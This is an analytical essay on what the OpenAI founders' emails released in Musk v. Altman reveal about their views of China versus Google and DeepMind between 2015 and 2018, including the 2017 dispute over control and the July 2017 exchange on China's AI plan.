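# China in the private messages of OpenAI's founders, 2015 to 2018

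## How the founders' messages became public and what they leave out

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders said they wanted to develop AI to benefit humanity, without having to earn a financial return. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, four of the eleven co-founders, wrote most of the messages that later became public through a lawsuit.

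In 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. That May he emailed Musk to ask whether the firm should launch a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, thought this was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the web forum LessWrong, includes the exchange. Musk became OpenAI's main early donor and left its board in February 2018. Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent the first job offers and circulated the draft launch announcement. Sutskever left a research post at Google to join, and became chief scientist. In March 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return, Altman became its chief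 executive and Brockman its chairman.

By 2024 OpenAI's leaders were publicly arguing that the United States and its democratic allies had to stay ahead of China in advanced AI. Did that argument revive a belief the founders had held privately between 2015 and 2018, or was it new?

### The lawsuit

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, and again in federal court that August, in Musk v. Altman. He alleged that he had given money to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business and enriched themselves. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, while Fortune (2025) puts it at around $45 million. The central legal question was whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, which requires the recipient to use the money for the donor's stated purpose.

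Musk had no written contract. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why anyone would invest tens of millions without one, Musk's lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). So many private messages became public in large part because the emails were the nearest thing to contract terms that either side could show a court.

OpenAI answered that the donations were unconditional, that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control, and that he was now trying to hold back a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. It countersued in April 2025.

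The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland, California. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury was advisory, and the judge adopted its verdict the same day. Each claim had its own cut-off date, which The American Bazaar gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). No jury has therefore decided whether the founders' messages amount to a promise, and the verdict does not help interpret them for other purposes.

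Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Local News Matters reported that the trial had covered only three of his dozens of claims and that his lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask permission to appeal before the others were resolved. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact, and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer, according to Fortune (2026). MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported on July 1 that she had since appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and others still open. As of that summer, the appeal was still a plan, and no court had ruled on it.

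### Who released what, and why

In an American civil suit, each side has to give the other the documents relevant to the claims, and most of these stay private. The public sees what a party attaches to a filing, shows to a jury or publishes on its own.

OpenAI was the first to publish any of the messages. In March 2024, within days of Musk's first lawsuit, it posted a handful of old emails on its website to show that Musk had agreed the laboratory would need a for-profit arm, and had wanted either to control that arm or to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

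Musk's lawyers made the next selection, in court filings of November 2024. They wanted to show that Altman and Brockman had kept Musk's support by assuring him that OpenAI would remain a charity. On September 21, 2017, for example, Altman wrote to Musk, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. She called the emails "highly suggestive" but thought the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

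OpenAI (2024) had replied in the meantime, on December 13, with a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which is also its argument. The post arranges emails and texts along a timeline in which Musk questions the nonprofit in November 2015, agrees to a for-profit in the summer of 2017, demands majority equity and absolute control that autumn, and leaves after the others refuse. The July 2017 exchange about China's national AI plan appears under the agreement on a for-profit.

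The fourth release came from OpenAI's attempt to avoid a trial. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment on four counts, meaning a ruling without a jury because the facts leave nothing for one to decide. The public version of the motion is redacted. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the request in January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The claims against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment survived, as did one against Microsoft for aiding and abetting, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). Lawyers on both sides picked documents for this batch, and the judge picked from theirs only to decide whether a jury could reasonably side with Musk. She found the evidence unclear enough to need a jury, as Bloomberg Government's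 *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported.

The trial exhibits of April and May 2026 came last. The two sides chose these hundreds of exhibits to persuade a jury. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers said the restructuring had been necessary to keep up in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, so the rival they named was a company rather than a country. The judge also limited the subject matter. When Molo asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, she ruled out existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity. Competition between states was presumably even further outside the scope of the trial.

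### The LessWrong compilation

Most people who quote the early messages take them from *OpenAI Email Archives*, which was online by November 2024. It lists the emails and texts in date order, with senders, recipients and subject lines. A paperclip symbol marks each item that came from one of OpenAI's two posts, so readers can see which items OpenAI chose to publish. The rest come from the court documents.

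The compiler used AI to transcribe the documents, then reported checking every email against the originals and finding one silently corrected typo and one missing email. The compiler now considers the text safe to quote without checking the source, except for exactly who was copied in and when. That note is undated and may be older than the items from OpenAI's December post, at least one of which has a small mismatch. An email from Altman about the first board, sent on November 20, 2015, has the time 10:48 in the compilation and 11:48 in OpenAI's post. The difference is unimportant here, but both versions are worth checking when the timing of a reply matters.

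### What is missing

The parties were fighting over nonprofit status and control. Nobody searched the founders' correspondence for views on China or had any reason to publish them for their own sake, so a message about China would become public only if it also bore on that dispute, as the July 2017 exchange did.

Musk's role in the case also determined whose messages became public. Musk or Shivon Zilis, an adviser who acted as a go-between for him and OpenAI, sent or received every item in the compilation except one note from a journalist to Musk's aide. The compilation has no messages exchanged only among Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, so it would not show any discussions of China they had among themselves. It also has no messages between September 2016 and June 2017, or between late April and mid-December 2018, after Musk had left the board.

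In the items from court documents, the redactions cover little besides names. Every longer blacked-out passage is in an item with a paperclip, so the party that selected those messages also published them with parts missing. One such passage comes directly after Brockman's reply in the China exchange. Another, in an email from Musk of February 2016, follows a remark about linking neural networks together and may well contain a technical idea. A third, in an email of December 2018, follows a sentence in which someone has removed the name of whoever holds "humanity's future". Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these passages is important.

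Conversations left even less of a record. The founders telephoned and met constantly, and their emails often only arrange the next call. In July 2017 Sutskever had an idea for getting exclusive access to advanced chips, and thought it "best to discuss on a call". Some talks survive only in a summary that Zilis sent to Musk afterwards. One commenter under the compilation, who had read leaked emails from comparable situations, concluded that people in such positions discuss power by phone to avoid a paper trail, and that they never hold a proper discussion of strategy. Another commenter thought this overstated, since the founders had clearly had long, reflective discussions from the beginning. On either view, the emails leave out much of what the founders said to each other.

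One gap in the record dates from December 2018. On December 17 Altman sent Musk an update on OpenAI's work, covering video-game tournaments, robot hands, language, and a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. He also offered to talk about fundraising and hardware, but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Musk replied five minutes later that he could probably meet on Wednesday evening in San Francisco. The next item is from December 26, when Musk told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year. The messages don't show whether the two had met by then or whether Altman had mentioned a figure.

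Fundraising and hardware are the kind of subjects on which another country might come up, as a source of money, a maker of chips or a competitor for both. But if Altman and Musk did meet that Wednesday, the emails would read the same whether they spent half an hour on China or never mentioned it.

If the founders' published messages from a whole year never mention China, that is some evidence that China did not weigh heavily with them, because people who worry about something constantly tend to mention it in writing. How strong the evidence is depends on how complete the record is, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose we start at even odds that China weighed heavily with the founders that year. With nearly all their messages published, the chance of finding no mention might be 10% if China had weighed heavily and 95% if it had not, so finding none would lower the probability from 50% to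 about 10%. With a record as patchy as this one, those chances might be 80% and 95%, and the probability would drop only to 46%.

Some gaps in the public record are more significant than others. OpenAI twice published selections meant to show that Musk had backed a for-profit, so a message from Musk giving China as the reason for one would have been very useful to it. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI also argued that it is "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI", which gave it a second reason to publish such messages. If it had many of them, it would probably have published more than the July 2017 exchange. A message that only expressed concern about Beijing, without discussing company structure or control, would have helped neither side in court, so its absence from the public record means very little.

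## The rival in the messages of 2015 to 2018: Google and DeepMind

In the oldest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, dated May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost definitely no, and that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that a "Manhattan Project for AI" might do it.

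The original Manhattan Project was the secret US Army programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, begun largely out of fear that Germany would get one first. Altman borrowed the idea of gathering the best scientists in one place, but his plan involved neither the army nor an enemy country. He thought he could get many of the top 50 or so researchers, and wanted to pay them as a start-up would if the work succeeded. In the email, he mentioned government only as a regulator, whose rules the project would obey and "aggressively support".

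A month later Altman proposed five people to govern the technology: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. None of them held public office. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. After the 2026 verdict, the law professor Dorothy Lund told The Philadelphia Inquirer that for-profit corporations under people like Musk and Altman were developing this technology, rather than some government-led initiative. Altman's 2015 plan had also left the government out, though he still wanted a nonprofit then.

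Google was the obvious company to worry about. It had bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million, and kept its founder, Demis Hassabis, in charge. It had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

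Musk also had a personal quarrel with Google. He testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species, and he traced OpenAI's origins to that insult, Fortune (2026) reported. In a July 2026 interview he again said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). As a litigant, Musk had a stake in this account, but his opponents agreed with him on this point. Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, and that at an early dinner about AI the first thing he remembered Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* includes both remarks.

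### Salaries, computers and "one mind to rule the world"

In a November 2015 email, Musk said he wanted to call the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The phrase alludes to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else. The email is among the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

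For the next few months the rivalry was mostly about staff. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and he asked Musk for permission to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote that the founding team got $100,000 each. Sutskever was the hardest to recruit. Musk said in his deposition that Page, Hassabis and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, did everything they could to keep him, and that Page stopped speaking to Musk when Sutskever left.

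On February 22, 2016, Musk told Brockman to offer more money. He wrote that DeepMind would beat OpenAI unless OpenAI got the best people in the world, and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If DeepMind won, he wrote, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk's messages repeatedly move like this from practical matters, such as salaries, to who would rule the world. In another email that year, he compared DeepMind to a team playing in the Super Bowl and OpenAI to one playing in the Puppy Bowl.

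Three days before the email about stress, Musk estimated in another email that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. In the same email he said it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so his figures are hard to use as forecasts.

Hassabis, whom Musk suspected of wanting to rule the world, disagreed with OpenAI about how to make AI safe. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that giving AI software away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. The sender's name is blacked out in the compilation, but the version of the email shown at trial identifies Hassabis. Sutskever partly agreed with him, and answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

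In December 2016 Musk wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that "Deepmind is moving very fast" (Exhibit 559). He feared OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, and thought that setting it up as a nonprofit might have been the wrong move because people felt less urgency. DeepMind had thus already given him a reason to reconsider seven months before the one exchange about China, in which he called China's plan "maybe another reason to change course".

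In 2017 the comparison with Google moved to computers. Sutskever explained in June that a university laboratory used to be able to compete, because Google's extra machines only let it run more experiments at once. Researchers had since learned to join hundreds of processors together for one large experiment, so a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times bigger to compete. On July 12 he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips on which researchers train neural networks, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and hoped that a new chip would put OpenAI on an almost equal footing with Google. He included no Chinese company or laboratory among those he thought worth comparing with OpenAI, nine days before Musk sent round the article on China's plan.

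### The 2017 dispute over control and the "AGI dictatorship"

By that July, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. They could not agree on who would control the company that came next.

On August 28, Zilis summarized the other two men's position for Musk. They would accept more control for Musk if he gave the company more time, or less control for less time. They insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Power over the company had to spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start a company.

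The talks went on anyway. A September table of proposed shareholdings, which Musk's adviser Jared Birchall described as Brockman and Sutskever's proposal, gave Musk 51.20% and the other three 11.01% each. On September 13 Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors, against three for the others. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him 25% of the influence, the least he would be comfortable with. Musk was therefore proposing to give up control, but the others had to trust him to go through with it.

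A week later Brockman and Sutskever told him they didn't. In a September 20 email to Musk and Altman with the subject "Honest Thoughts", they wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying he hated the job. Musk had argued that their power to resign would keep him in check. They disagreed, because once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it and could carry on without them.

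They then wrote that Musk's proposal conflicted with OpenAI's goal, which was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and for the same reason they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered to him and how AGI connected to his "political goals".

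This email states the founders' fear more clearly than anything else in the record, and its reasoning is more general than Musk's remarks about DeepMind. Brockman and Sutskever objected to anyone having the option, so their argument did not depend on Musk or Hassabis being a bad man.

Their choice of Hassabis as the example also suggests that Musk worried more about him than about Beijing. They were trying to persuade Musk, who had warned them only two months earlier that China would do "whatever it takes" to get their work. A one-party state is a textbook dictatorship, so if Musk had been as worried about Beijing, it would have been at least as good an example. But the letter was about who should run a company, and the head of a rival laboratory is a natural comparison for that, so the omission of China is only modest evidence.

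Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived. He wrote that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. OpenAI has since written that it came close to accepting his terms but refused because unilateral control would have been contrary to its mission. In 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers she suspected a number of people did not want to put humanity's future "in Mr. Musk's hands" either, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

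### Musk's forecasts about Google in 2018

On January 31, 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on neural networks. Google had 83. Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT came next, with 20 to 30 each. Within an hour, Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought everyone except Google would become irrelevant without immediate and dramatic action.

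As Brockman pointed out that evening, a count of conference papers is weak evidence for so strong a forecast, because OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers. Karpathy had better arguments. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and he guessed that it was now spending nearer half a billion a year. Google's parent, Alphabet, had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, so it could pay for DeepMind with 2.5% of that. OpenAI could not raise money on this scale. Worse, it might be helping Google "for free" by publishing, since Google could copy any advance and apply it with far more machines. Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for the research out of car sales. Musk forwarded this the next day as exactly right, though he thought that even with Tesla, the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

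Some of Musk's gloom may have been bargaining, because a merger with Tesla would have given him the control that the others had refused him in September. But his fear was probably real, since he said much the same to people with whom he had nothing to bargain over. He told his Neuralink associates in 2016, and he told Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the video-game company Valve, in November 2018, long after leaving the board. He wrote to Newell that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, and that he hoped Tesla's hardware had at least "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

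Zilis was also worried about Hassabis. On February 16, 2018, around the time Musk told the others that he was leaving the board, she texted him that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She called slowing him down the only non-negotiable good action she could see, and thought it irresponsible not to look for a way to do it. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully and suggested they talk by phone that night. What she had in mind is unknown. That July she passed on a rumour, which she had heard from Altman and another friend, that some of DeepMind's inner group met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they thought Hassabis might spy on them. The rumour is third-hand and therefore poor evidence about Hassabis, but its spread is good evidence that OpenAI's circle spent a lot of time thinking about him.

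When Musk left, he explained his decision to the staff at a meeting of 50 or 60 people. Joshua Achiam, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that Musk raised concerns about what would happen if DeepMind reached AGI first, and that "it sounded like he wanted to race", according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live. Local News Matters reported that several of the safety staff questioned Musk about the implications of starting a race. Achiam told Musk that a race was unsafe because so much about AGI was unknown, and Musk called him a jackass.

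Musk denied the incident in his own testimony, and Achiam has an interest in the outcome because he holds a stake in OpenAI worth more than $10 million. The American Bazaar reported that Achiam's colleagues later gave him a trophy with a golden jackass and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety", which lends his account some support. The trophy does not confirm what Musk said about DeepMind, but OpenAI (2024) had already given a similar account in its first post about the lawsuit. It wrote that Musk left saying that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself.

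On December 26, 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0%, "Not 1%". He had linked to an article about DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero and commented that "they are doing a lot more than this". OpenAI's published copy omits a name from the sentence about humanity's future, and the trial exhibit shows that the name is Demis. In this one case, a redaction that could have hidden a remark about a foreign government hid another reference to DeepMind.

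Altman asked to meet and discuss how to raise the percentage. Musk told him that OpenAI was still no serious counterweight and would only fall further behind, and repeated his 2016 advice to always overestimate competitors. OpenAI's later success does not quite refute this forecast, because Musk had assumed no "dramatic change in execution and resources", and OpenAI began taking investors' money within months. In October 2020, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI could not come close to matching DeepMind without many billions of dollars.

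### Counting the names

Anyone can find a dozen striking quotations in a long correspondence, so these examples could give a false impression. A count is harder to skew. The compilation has 76 messages from 2015 to 2018, under 30 headings. Each email, each turn in a text conversation and each of the few forwarded messages from outsiders counts as one message. Readers' comments and the "Google" in links to shared files are excluded.

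| | Google, DeepMind or Hassabis | China | Russia or any other foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, including subject lines (of 76) | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Messages whose own text refers to it | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Headings with at least one such message (of 30) | 13 | 1 | 0 |

All three China messages come from the July 2017 exchange. They count as China messages because of their shared subject line, the headline of the article Musk sent. Only Musk's opening message refers to China in its body, where he calls it "they".

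A search for country names also brings up false hits. Two updates on OpenAI's robot hand mention "Chinese balls", which the hand was to learn to spin. Germany appears once, in a journalist's email, because Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had given an interview there.

All four founders named Google or DeepMind at least once, and together they wrote 16 of the 19 messages. Karpathy wrote two and Zilis one. Two messages mention Google only in passing. In one, Zilis noted that Sutskever had given up a Google salary, and in the other, Altman noted that OpenAI was moving its computing from Google to Microsoft. Several others are about pay or processors and express no fear for the world. On a generous reading, six treat a victory for Google as bad for people outside OpenAI: Altman's of May 2015, Musk's of February 2016, "Honest Thoughts", and three more from Musk in 2018. By the same standard, at most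 one message about China qualifies.

Google came up whenever the founders discussed money, so it was more likely than China to enter the record of this lawsuit. Still, both sides selected many messages about Google. Of the 19 in the compilation, 13 come from the court documents and six from OpenAI's own posts. Seven of the exhibits that The Verge had listed by May 1, 2026 contain further messages from these years about Google, DeepMind or Hassabis that the compilation lacks. The China exchange appears twice in that list, as Exhibits 93 and 631, and The Verge's summaries mention no other message about a foreign state's AI. The closest is the mention of a planned public letter on autonomous weapons in Zilis's July 2018 email to Musk.

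PC Gamer quotes one more private document, a set of undated notes that mention "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever" and conclude, "gotta get there first". PC Gamer attributes the notes to Altman, which is doubtful because they read like a diary and the diary in this case was Brockman's. It also suggests that "brain" might refer to neural chips, but Google Brain seems much more likely. If so, both of the competitors named in the notes were laboratories belonging to the same American company.

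### Would the same fear apply to a state?

The founders described the danger in similar terms for years. In his draft of the launch announcement in December 2015, Musk warned against the power of digital intelligence becoming "overly concentrated", and in his revision Altman warned against concentrating AI "in the hands of the few". In April 2016 Musk wanted the power of AI spread widely and "not controlled by any one company or person". Brockman had given the reasoning a month earlier in a draft answer for Wired, where he argued that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. By that reasoning, the danger is a single owner of AGI whom nobody else is strong enough to resist.

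This reasoning applies to governments as well as companies. Altman's argument in his email of May 2015, that AI is coming anyway and so someone other than Google had better build it first, works just as well with the Chinese government in Google's place. A government even seems worse, since it already has an army and a police force. In January 2016 Sutskever worried about "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware", which could describe a state as easily as a firm. Anyone who feared Google for the founders' reasons should also have feared a state if they thought it might build AI first.

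The founders feared Google because it had the processors, the researchers and the results, and they kept checking its lead in all of these. Nobody in the 76 messages names a Chinese company or laboratory, or estimates how many GPUs one had. The founders could have agreed that AGI under Beijing's control would be terrible and still have spent no time on it because they thought it wouldn't happen.

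Their remedies don't carry over well to a foreign government either. OpenAI competed with Google by hiring its staff and raising salaries. Against Musk, Brockman and Sutskever wanted a board that could overrule him and a time limit on his control. Zilis hoped that Musk could influence Hassabis personally. These methods restrain a company or its boss, and they work because a government enforces contracts and, in Altman's plan, regulates. A board of directors cannot overrule a foreign government. Publishing research would not restrain it and might well help it, although Karpathy had the same complaint about Google. A race against a nuclear-armed government, unlike one against Google, also carries a risk of war.

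The analogy fails most seriously as an argument that America must win. The founders objected to any single owner of AGI, including an American government with sole control of it or Google, which is as American as OpenAI. Their fear supports a national race only if one also assumes that a democracy would use or share such power more safely than an autocracy would. There is a decent case for that, since elections and courts restrain governments. The founders may have believed it, but none of them wrote it in these messages. When Brockman sent Musk the draft launch announcement in November 2015, he said he wanted people to talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

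## The July 2017 emails about China's national AI plan

On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Early the next morning, Elon Musk emailed a newspaper article about it to Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Brockman's reply described a future for OpenAI that ended in a "government project". The published exchange is only three emails long, but the founders' other published messages from 2015 to 2018 contain nothing similar.

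### The plan and the article

The State Council finished its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 8 and released it on July 20, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), produced by specialists in Chinese technology policy. The plan set the goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, as quoted in Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

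The plan had three phases. Feldman (2017), writing for a website that ranks supercomputers, reported that the government expected AI to be worth 10 trillion yuan, or $1.49 trillion, to the economy by 2030. Quartz reported $150 billion. Both figures are right, because the plan set one target for the AI industry itself and another, ten times larger, for related industries. Feldman also reported that the government considered AI critical to national security, and that it meant to attract top talent and speed up work on the core technology, as it had done with supercomputers.

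Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich point out. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), published less than two weeks after the plan, described a country already full of AI conferences, chatbot start-ups and self-driving car projects. Anyone in San Francisco who had been watching China closely would have had plenty to write about before that July, but Musk's email came about a day after a newspaper story.

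The article that brought China into the founders' emails was *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (Mozur, 2017), from The New York Times. As OpenAI later summarized it, China planned to match American AI research facilities by 2020 and lead the world ten years later. It wanted AI for farming, manufacturing, homeland security and surveillance. The article was also partly about DeepMind. According to Quartz, the Times linked China's ambitions to the victories of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, over the best Chinese and South Korean players.

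### The three emails

Musk sent the email at 3:34 a.m., with the article's headline as the subject line. It contained a link and two sentences. The first was "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop."

"They" probably means the Chinese government, since the headline begins with "Beijing", but it could include Chinese companies. Some retellings replace "They" with "China", which is a fair paraphrase but not Musk's wording. In its list of trial exhibits, The Verge summarizes Exhibit 631 as Musk writing that China "will do whatever it takes", but keeps "They" in its summary of Exhibit 93, which contains the same exchange.

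"Obtain" is also vaguer than "steal", since a government could obtain what OpenAI developed by hiring away its staff, buying one of its suppliers or reading its papers. Musk had twice used "whatever it takes" about hiring in February 2016. Espionage is still the most natural reading of such a sentence about a foreign government.

Musk's second sentence was "Maybe another reason to change course." "Another" means he already had at least one reason, though he wasn't sure this one counted, since he wrote "maybe." He did not explain which course he meant, presumably because the other two knew.

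Brockman answered at 1:18 that afternoon, nearly ten hours later. He began "100% agreed" and continued "We think the path must be", followed by three numbered steps:

1. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit doing AI research until the end of 2017.
2. From 2018 it would be a for-profit, working on hardware as well as AI research.
3. "Government project (when: ??)"

After the list comes a blacked-out passage, apparently a sentence or two long, and then Brockman's initials.

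Musk's reply is also timestamped 1:18 p.m., so either he answered within a minute or one of the times is wrong. He did not respond to any of the three steps. He wanted to talk that Saturday or Sunday, July 22 or 23, about a "tentative game plan" of his own. If he did answer that quickly, his plan probably did not come from the email. No published message describes the weekend conversation or the game plan.

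Sutskever received all three emails, but no reply from him has been made public. Brockman's "we" presumably included him, and he could have objected if it didn't.

Sam Altman is not a named recipient of any of the July 2017 emails. Musk's last email also went to someone whose name OpenAI blacked out, but that person is unlikely to be Altman, because elsewhere in the same post OpenAI hid Altman's email address and left his name visible. The Verge describes the people in Exhibit 93 as Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money.

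Altman's absence from the exchange was normal for that summer. He is also not named on Sutskever's long emails of June 12, July 12 and July 20, and he first appears in the summer's published emails on August 11. But because he is absent, the exchange is not evidence of what he thought about China in 2017. He may have agreed with all of it, or he may not have heard about it until later.

### The blacked-out passage

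The hidden text comes directly after "Government project", so it might explain what Brockman meant, but it could equally be about chips or the weekend's schedule. OpenAI published the exchange to show that Musk had supported a for-profit, so it is unlikely to have hidden a sentence that helped to show this, but that still leaves many possibilities.

The trial copies are the obvious place to look. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to make admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. each day. The trial copy of at least one other email, sent in December 2018 about "humanity's future", restored a name that OpenAI had removed.

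The Verge's summaries show that the court's thread is longer than the one OpenAI published. After Brockman's three steps, Musk thanks the team for their work and offers some of them Tesla Model 3 cars, and Birchall says he will be in touch with the details. Neither summary includes what Brockman wrote between the third step and Musk's response. The passage may be blacked out in the court's copies too, or the journalists may have thought it too dull to include.

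### What was already under way

The founders' emails and texts from that summer, together with the trial exhibits, give the order of events.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 13 | Musk asks for the cheapest way to make sure computing power is not a constraint |
| July 12 | Sutskever writes that OpenAI will need large amounts of capital |
| July 13 | Musk tells Brockman that a nonprofit may no longer be the right structure |
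| July 20 | Sutskever lists the design of a for-profit among the next tasks; China releases its plan |
| July 21 | Musk sends the article and Brockman replies with three steps |
| August 11 | OpenAI's program beats a top player at the video game Dota 2, and Musk calls for the "next step" |
| August 28 | Shivon Zilis, the go-between, sends Musk a list of open questions about his control of the new company |

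Sutskever's email of July 12 had the subject line "The business of building AGI". He thought the 5,000 GPUs he wanted would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, although he believed AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. He called funding the biggest piece outside OpenAI's direct control.

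The next day Brockman met Musk and proposed a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips. That evening he texted Zilis that the conversation had "turned into talking about structure". Musk had told him that a nonprofit was definitely right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which he did not list.

A week later, at 1:56 p.m. on July 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman one of his regular updates, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*. Under "Coming up" he listed "Designing the for-profit structure", negotiating the terms of the merger with Cerebras, and more checks on the company. Musk sent the article less than fourteen hours later. Brockman's second step, a for-profit that would do both AI research and hardware, therefore restates Sutskever's list from the previous afternoon and adds a date.

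Musk's timing also had little to do with China. On August 11, after the Dota victory, he wrote to the other three, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." He may have meant that the publicity would help to raise money. But if China's plan had made the change urgent, he would have had no reason to wait three weeks until after the Dota match.

### Theft, competition or a convenient argument

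Musk's wording suggests a fear of theft, since his sentence is about China getting hold of OpenAI's work. The prediction seems to have been his own, because OpenAI's summary of the article mentions only targets and uses for AI. But the visible part of Brockman's reply doesn't deal with theft. Someone worried about spies might propose background checks, better computer security or fewer publications, while Brockman proposed a for-profit with hardware. Any security measures he had in mind were either redacted or never in the email.

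In the July email, Musk assumes that OpenAI is ahead and has something valuable that China wants. His wording fits a fear of being overtaken much less well, although that was the subject of the article and is what people usually mean by a race. When he feared that a competitor was ahead, he said so plainly, as in his emails about DeepMind.

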